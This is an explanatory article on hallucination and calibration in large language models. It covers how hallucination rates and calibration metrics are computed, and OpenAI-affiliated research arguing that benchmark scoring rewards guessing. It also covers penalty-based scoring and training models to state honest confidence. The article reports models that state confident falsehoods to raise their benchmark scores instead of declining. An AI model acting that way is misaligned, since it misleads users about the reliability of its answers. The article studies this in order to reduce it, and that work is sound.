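# Hallucination and calibration of large language models across developers and regions

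## What a hallucination rate and a calibration score measure

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions and summarises documents. Such assistants sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as truths. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source the model was given. A related fault is poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right.

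Researchers measure hallucination and miscalibration with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the outputs. A grader, now usually another model but sometimes a person, marks each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, which means the model declined to answer or said it did not know. Two published figures with the same name are often based on different definitions and calculations, so comparing models requires first knowing how each figure was calculated.

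### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separate factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary that says the agency rejected it. A grader can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article. To grade a closed-book question, which the model answers from training alone without documents or web search, the grader needs a reliable answer from another source.

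An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document, "Paris" is unfaithful to the source, even though the games did take place there. A low hallucination rate on a summarisation test is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will do on closed-book questions, and vice versa.

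Bang and colleagues also defend a narrower definition than the common one. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they consider the answer wrong but not a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. The distinction helps identify causes, since more recent data would fix this error and caution would not. But it is hard to apply because few people outside a model's developer can search its training data. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models learned from it. Most benchmarks simply count the Tokyo answer as an error.

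### Three rates from one set of results

A hallucination rate is the number of wrong or unsupported outputs divided by a total, and the choice of total varies. For example, a model asked 100 questions might give c = 50 correct answers and w = 20 wrong ones, and decline d = 30 questions.

| Total below the line | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | w / (c + w + d) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
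| Attempted questions | w / (c + w) | 20 / 70 = 29% |
| Questions without a correct answer | w / (w + d) | 20 / 50 = 40% |

The 20% is the chance that the model answers a question falsely. The 29% is the chance that an answer it gives is false, which is the relevant figure for a user who already has an answer. The 40% is how often the model makes up an answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one.

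Published benchmarks use different denominators. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions, as does *KGHaluBench* (2026) when checking whether a model knows the subject of a question at all. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care assistants, divides by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does the same for hard knowledge questions, but also includes partly correct answers in the total.

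The choice of denominator can make two models with similar error rates look very different. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia and counted unverifiable answers as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, declined 83%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-4o got 45% wrong and the Llama model 48%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were 43% for GPT-4o and 8% for the Llama model. As a share of the questions each model declined or got wrong, they were 91% and 9%. The small model looks far more reliable by the last two measures, but it answered only 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

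A hallucination rate can mislead whichever denominator it uses. A model that declines every question scores a perfect 0% over all questions. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrong scores 100% over the questions it did not answer correctly, because it never declined. A reader can calculate all three rates from accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and the abstention share, but cannot convert one rate into another from that rate alone.

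The hallucination rate for long texts can be measured per claim or per text, and the two rates can differ widely. If 5% of claims are false, independently of one another, and each text contains ten claims, about 40% of texts contain at least one false claim. For essay-length answers, Bang and colleagues had a model split each text into small claims, which a grader then checked one by one against Wikipedia.

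### Where a confidence figure comes from

Measuring a hallucination rate requires only a model's answers and a grader. Measuring calibration also requires a number for how sure the model was of each answer, which researchers usually get in one of three ways.

The oldest way to measure a model's confidence uses token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the confidence in option B. Developers' interfaces report the logarithm of this number, the log-probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, convert it back to a probability and divide by the sum over the answer letters, so that the options add up to 1. Free text is harder because the probability of one answer is split among different strings,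 such as "Paris" and "It is Paris". Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often skews token probabilities. Michael and colleagues also point out that when a model reasons before answering and writes "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C in the next line reflects that sentence more than any doubt about the question.

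Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often the same answer comes back. An answer that appears in four of five samples gets a confidence of 80%. For free text, answers with the same meaning usually count as the same answer even if their wording differs, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will wrongly appear certain.

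Asking the model to state the probability that its answer is correct takes even less compute, but the stated values tend to be coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, label short film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values over the whole set, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Such coarse values limit a user's control over how many doubtful answers to discard. Discarding the least confident 23.6% left answers that were 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% required discarding 39.7%, because there was no confidence value between those two cutoffs.

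Outsiders can always use repeated sampling and stated confidence with a closed model, whose developer sells access but does not release the weights, because these methods need only the model's output. They can use token probabilities only if the developer provides them, and access has shrunk. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and that Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, but only in some configurations.

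Whether an OpenAI model returns token log-probabilities seems to depend on whether reasoning is turned on. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a programmer reports getting log-probabilities from both models with the reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *model guidance* lists that setting for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If this restriction still applies, nobody outside OpenAI can read token probabilities from those last two models.

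Without access to a model's internals, researchers cannot use many of the published methods for measuring confidence. Of the 27 methods compared in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 need that access and 11 use only the model's outputs. Comparisons that include the leading closed models therefore rely on the confidence that models state, which they tend to give in round numbers.

### The calibration metrics

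Suppose a model gives n answers. Answer i has confidence pᵢ, between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level t, a fraction t of the answers given at that confidence are right.

To draw a reliability diagram, the researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width plus one for answers with exactly 100% confidence, while Hsiao uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

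Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal. With nₘ answers in bin m, accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the distances before averaging them, so one badly wrong bin weighs more:

RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / n) · (accₘ − confₘ)² )

Neither of them has a sign. In the results of Michael and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 has an ECE of 0.15 on a set of science questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECE of 0.15 on a set of true-or-false questions. The o3 figure comes from too little confidence (83% average confidence, 98% accuracy) and the Gemini figure from too much (99% and 85%). The overconfidence gap supplies the direction:

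overconfidence gap = average confidence − accuracy

The gap can be zero even when a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because the two errors can cancel. ECE still includes both errors if they fall in different bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

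Hsiao prefers it for small samples. With 300 answers per task, matching the resolution of his pooled analysis would leave only five or six answers in each bin. The accuracy of five answers can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some calibration error by chance.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, asks whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. Let W be the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence and T the number of ties:

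AUROC = (W + T / 2) / (number right × number wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so halving all of a model's confidence scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but may make its ECE much worse.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose model A gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Its accuracy is 66% and its average confidence is 78%, so it is overconfident by 12 points. The 90% group is right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20, and the 60% group is right 60% of the time, a gap of 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

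Model B also gets 66 of its 100 answers right, and states 66% confidence every time.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Overconfidence gap | 12 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.224 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. Model A's confidence is too high but slightly informative, since its 90% answers are right more often than its 60% answers. Model A's fault is also easier to correct, because relabelling cannot help distinguish between model B's answers. A user who has measured how often model A is right at each confidence level can read its "90%" as 70%, which gives it zero ECE, a Brier score of 0.222 and the same AUROC as before.

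The same effect occurs with real data. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets and, as a baseline, replaced its stated confidence with random numbers. The random numbers had an average ECE of 0.223, slightly better than the 0.235 for stated confidence. AUROC ranked the two correctly, at 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.482 for the random numbers. If ECE is reported without AUROC or a similar measure, a model may therefore score well with meaningless confidence figures.

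A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Hu and colleagues note that a calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. If it answers every question without expressing its uncertainty, those errors appear as statements of fact.

### What abstention adds

Hallucination rates and calibration scores are connected by a model's decision to answer or decline. In the simplest account, a model answers when its confidence exceeds some threshold and declines otherwise. Abstention then shows whether the model acts on its uncertainty, which a stated probability cannot show. Hu and colleagues describe how, in a medical setting, a model may report low confidence in a diagnosis but still give it because its training favours a response. Prompts and scoring that rewards guessing can both change the threshold.

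But a model's decision to answer or decline shows only whether its confidence was above or below some threshold, and the threshold is usually unknown. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model attempted 70 and got 71% of those right. Its average confidence in those answers might have been 71%, which would be good calibration, or 99%, which would be an overconfidence gap of 28 points. The counts of correct, wrong and declined answers would be the same in both cases, and so would all three hallucination rates.

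To get more points, a tester has to query the model again. The tester can repeat the benchmark with instructions to answer only when at least 50% sure, then 75%, then 90%, and check whether accuracy on the attempted questions is at least as high as each threshold. The tester can also make the model answer the 30 questions it declined. If it gets 6 right, or 20%, it had declined questions it was likely to get wrong. If it gets 21 right, or 70%, it did about as well as on the questions it chose to answer, so its refusals had little to do with what it knew.

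## Why language models guess: training, scoring and model size

Most current models would hallucinate less if they declined every question on which they were unsure. Yet many answer almost everything, including questions they have little chance of getting right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers the best-known explanation. It argues that pre-training, the first pass over a large body of text, leads a model to make false statements even if that text contains no errors. Post-training could then teach the model to decline. But most benchmarks give a declined question the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who choose models by their benchmark scores tend to choose models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published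 in *Nature*, restates the argument and adds experiments.

### From writing text to judging it

The argument about pre-training begins with a simpler task than writing, which is to decide whether a plausible text belongs to the set of valid texts (V) or the set of texts containing errors (E). Kalai and colleagues call this task "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are picked at random from E.

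Any language model can do this labelling, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let p̂(x) be the model's probability for text x, and |E| the number of possible errors. The rule is to label x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The theorem connects mistakes in labelling with mistakes in writing:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that contains errors, and err_IIV is the share of test items it mislabels. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is also small after pre-training. If a model mislabels 10% of the items and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it writes is wrong.

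The factor of two comes from the cutoff. If the model accepts a false text as valid, that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The model can also reject valid texts. If the valid texts below the cutoff make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test, and a calibrated model puts about 30% of its own output below the cutoff. Valid texts can fill very little of that share, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, close to 30% of the output, must be errors.

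The theorem predicts different error rates for different kinds of content. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so correct and incorrect spellings are easy to tell apart, and a trained model rarely misspells a word. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

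### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. If the training text omits a person's birthday, nothing else in the text implies it, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The theory uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face such gaps. The share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. If 20 of the 100 birds recorded in a notebook belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about one in five.

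Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already applied this estimate to language models. They assumed training documents with no false statements and at most one arbitrary fact each, and a model that writes without a prompt. They also assumed that the facts missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true. With n documents, the following bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

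hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

Their example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. If half of all such sentences in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the ones it writes.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them that are the only answered example of their prompt, and m the smallest number of wrong answers available for any prompt. Then, again with at least 99% probability:

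err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples but only 7.7% with one million. The paper's rule of thumb that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong in this case is therefore accurate only for very large training sets. The bound cannot be much higher than 18.0%, because a calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate of about 20%.

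The theory correctly predicts that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It is less able to explain why models have often invented titles of books and articles, since most real ones also appear many times, on web pages, CVs and publication lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest a different cause, that a model may lack the capacity to store all the titles.

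In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in which the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once in training. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, hallucination fell by half in some cases, while miscalibration rose. The formula for the minimum error rate allows for this trade-off because it subtracts miscalibration.

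### Why a calibrated pre-trained model still errs

In these theorems, "calibration" describes the text a model generates, not a confidence figure attached to an answer. The term δ compares the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff of 1/|E| with the share of the training distribution that does, and it is zero when the two are equal.

Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because it minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts above the cutoff, training could lower the cross-entropy by multiplying those probabilities by a single number slightly above 1 and scaling down the rest. Training would therefore not have settled at that point.

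A model that always writes "I don't know" when asked for a birthday makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly if that text usually gives a date. A calibrated model writes a date about as often as the training text does, and if it has never seen the person's birthday, that date is a guess. Cleaning the training data or adding examples of "I don't know" does not remove this problem as long as some people's birthdays are missing from the data.

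A pre-trained model that never errs on such facts must therefore have a large δ. Its stated confidence in its answers could still match its accuracy perfectly, even though it writes "I don't know" far more often than people do.

### Larger models and the effect of post-training

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The match was worse after post-training with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others.

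Kalai and Vempala reprint the GPT-4 plots to support their theory that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. They acknowledge that this support is indirect, because the plots show the probabilities of the four answer letters in multiple-choice questions, while their theorem is about facts in generated text.

Later results do not support a general rule that larger assistants have better-calibrated confidence. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They measured calibration with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network),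 had an error of 0.575, compared with 0.453 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 0.160 for GPT-5. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is cheaper and less accurate than GPT-5, had an error of 0.164. These results do not contradict Kadavath and colleagues' finding about pre-trained models, which concerned probabilities inside the model rather than the confidence that post-trained models state.

It may even be easier for a small model to recognise what it cannot answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In *HalluLens*, the small Llama model declined most of the Wikipedia questions, which shows that small models can at least be cautious.

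### Right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Post-training can reduce errors from pre-training, but the result depends on what developers reward. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

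Suppose a model is asked for 1,000 people's birthdays and knows none of them. If it names a random date each time, it will get about three right and make about 997 false statements. A model that declines every question makes no false statements but scores lower on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, an unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a hallucinated answer. Giving a model web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds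 nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Human preferences may also encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that post-training often uses a reward model trained on people's ratings to score outputs, and that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. New benchmark rules alone would not correct that bias.

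### A penalty that sets the confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects:

expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

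A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9. The table shows the expected score for an answer at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model that is 70% sure should answer at t = 0.5 and decline at t = 0.9. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, which the *Nature* version corrects). The net score on AA-Omniscience is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses the same penalty as t = 0.5.

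Some national examinations have penalized wrong answers for years. The proposal would also state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and apply the rule in the main benchmarks instead of a separate hallucination test. A single model could then score best at every penalty by changing how often it declines to answer, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines may score best under one penalty and a model that rarely declines under another.

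### Two small models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that models answer without access to outside sources. OpenAI used it to show that gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini have similar accuracy but very different error rates. Kalai and colleagues later ran the test on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, both with the plain question and with an instruction to make a best guess.

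| Run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature* version, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature* version, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature* version, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| *Nature* version, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

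In OpenAI's figures, the older o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong and o4-mini got 76% wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than both.

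The instruction to guess reversed the models' ranking on accuracy. It also gives a rough check on whether GPT-5-mini had been declining questions it would have got wrong. With the instruction, the share of the test it answered rose by about 62 percentage points and the share it got right rose by about 6. Its accuracy on the extra questions was therefore around 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had chosen to answer without the instruction. It had tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right, but a comparison by accuracy alone would have counted those refusals against it.

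### What happens when the question states the penalty

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues also test whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. With this method, a model writes two independent answers, compares them, and declines to answer if they disagree. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer the SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The table gives each result without and with this check.

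| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Score at penalty 1, plain question | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at penalty 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

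The check lowered every model's accuracy with the plain question, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It improved every score with a stated rule, but the difference is partly due to a change in the method. When the instructions told the models to guess, the check led them to pick the better of their two answers instead of refusing.

Stating the penalty also helped, even without the check. At penalty 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but they remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

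### Training a model to report its confidence

If scoring encourages models to guess, a different reward in training should make them express uncertainty more often. Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

Wu and colleagues first used the threshold rule itself as the reward. For each problem they picked t at random between 0 and 1, stated the rule in the prompt, and gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. But the trained model declined about equally often whatever the value of t, and too often even at t = 0, where it should always have answered. They concluded that random thresholds made the reward too noisy for the model to learn one consistent policy.

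Their successful version takes the threshold out of the prompt. The model writes an answer and a confidence p, and the reward averages its score over every threshold from 0 to 1, treating the model as answering when t is at most p and declining when t is higher. To keep the penalties finite, Wu and colleagues rescaled the points to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. The average then works out as:

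reward for a correct answer = 2p − p²
reward for a wrong answer = −p²

If a model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses 0.09. The model does best by solving more problems and stating confidence that matches its true chance of being right.

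Another version took the confidence from the critic, a network that the training algorithm already uses to predict whether an answer will earn a reward. The table compares both versions with the original model and two commercial ones.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
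| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Trained, confidence from critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |

On mathematics, the small model's calibration error was close to GPT-5's when the small model stated its confidence, and lower than GPT-5's with the critic. The small model also separated right answers from wrong ones better than either commercial model, as measured by AUROC, although it solved far fewer problems. The comparison favours the small model in one respect, because Wu and colleagues trained it for this task and only prompted the others for a confidence figure.

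SimpleQA is a harder test of the method because the training included no factual questions. Wu and colleagues say the small model's calibration error there is on par with that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their figures support this for Gemini, at 0.459 against 0.451, but Grok 4's error was 0.307 and GPT-5's only 0.098. Training on mathematics had roughly halved the small model's calibration error on factual questions, but the remaining error must be almost entirely overconfidence, because only 5.8% of its answers were right. Its average stated confidence was probably about 50%.

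The method can also mark doubtful steps within a long solution. If the model is 80% confident in each of ten steps, multiplying these gives 11% for the whole solution, so the total can look well calibrated while each step is overconfident. Using the lowest confidence of any step as the total instead encourages the model to identify the weak step. On BeyondAIME, this raised AUROC for single steps from 0.617 in the original model to 0.788.

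A simpler approach is to give the model a fixed reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The developer has to choose the size of that reward in advance, whereas if a model states its confidence, users can decide for themselves how confident it must be before they accept an answer.

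### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no training method can produce a language model free of hallucination. Their proof applies to any class of models that a program can list one by one, which includes all current ones. They label the models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct output for s₀ as something other than what h₀ writes, for s₁ as something other than what h₁ writes, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct output for each input sᵢ instead differs from what every model from h₀ to hᵢ writes, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

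The proof is valid, but its assumptions limit what it implies for real models. It constructs a "truth" so that the models on the list fail, and does not show that the answers to real questions have this form. It also allows exactly one correct output for each input and counts any other output as a hallucination. "I don't know" therefore counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else, even though it states nothing false about the question.

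The proof also does not account for how often each input occurs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that errors on infinitely many inputs are unavoidable for some definitions of the truth, but prove that the total probability of those inputs can be made as close to zero as desired. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone asks one. This result requires enough good training data, and real data fall short of that for rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Rare facts are therefore a bigger obstacle in practice than the limits of computation.

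Suzuki and colleagues allow several acceptable outputs for each input. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every input, a program that always wrote it would never hallucinate, so the impossibility proof works only if that answer is unacceptable for some inputs. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful program, which answers what it can look up in a database of questions and answers or compute with a calculator, and otherwise writes "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", which have had only pre-training.

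This answers, in principle, the claim that hallucination is inevitable. In practice, a model that declines whenever it is unsure will still state a falsehood if its training has made it confident of one, and the negative scores at high penalties show that models are often confident and wrong. Declining also loses correct answers. When GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, its accuracy was almost 6 points lower than when it guessed. Developers can reduce hallucination as far as they like, but the number of useful answers they give up depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

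### Objections to OpenAI's diagnosis

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which models repeat common human misconceptions, as evidence that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. Penalizing wrong answers does not encourage a model to abstain if it has learned a misconception with high confidence. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training data as a separate cause of hallucination and say that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their account of scoring therefore applies to errors made under uncertainty, and does not establish what share of all hallucinations those are.

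The evidence that benchmarks cause guessing is also mostly an argument from incentives. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says they encourage developers to build models that guess. Developers can resist that incentive, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions at a time when accuracy dominated the leaderboards. When Wu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error on BeyondAIME fell from 0.632 to 0.560 and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.786. The reward therefore improved this model's stated confidence, though much less than a reward for honest confidence did.

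Another objection is that benchmarks with penalties for wrong answers already exist and have not solved the problem. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers focus mostly on a few leaderboards, which rarely include hallucination tests. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. So far they have shown that stated penalties would favour one method of reducing hallucination on one benchmark. No one has tested whether developers would train different models as a result.

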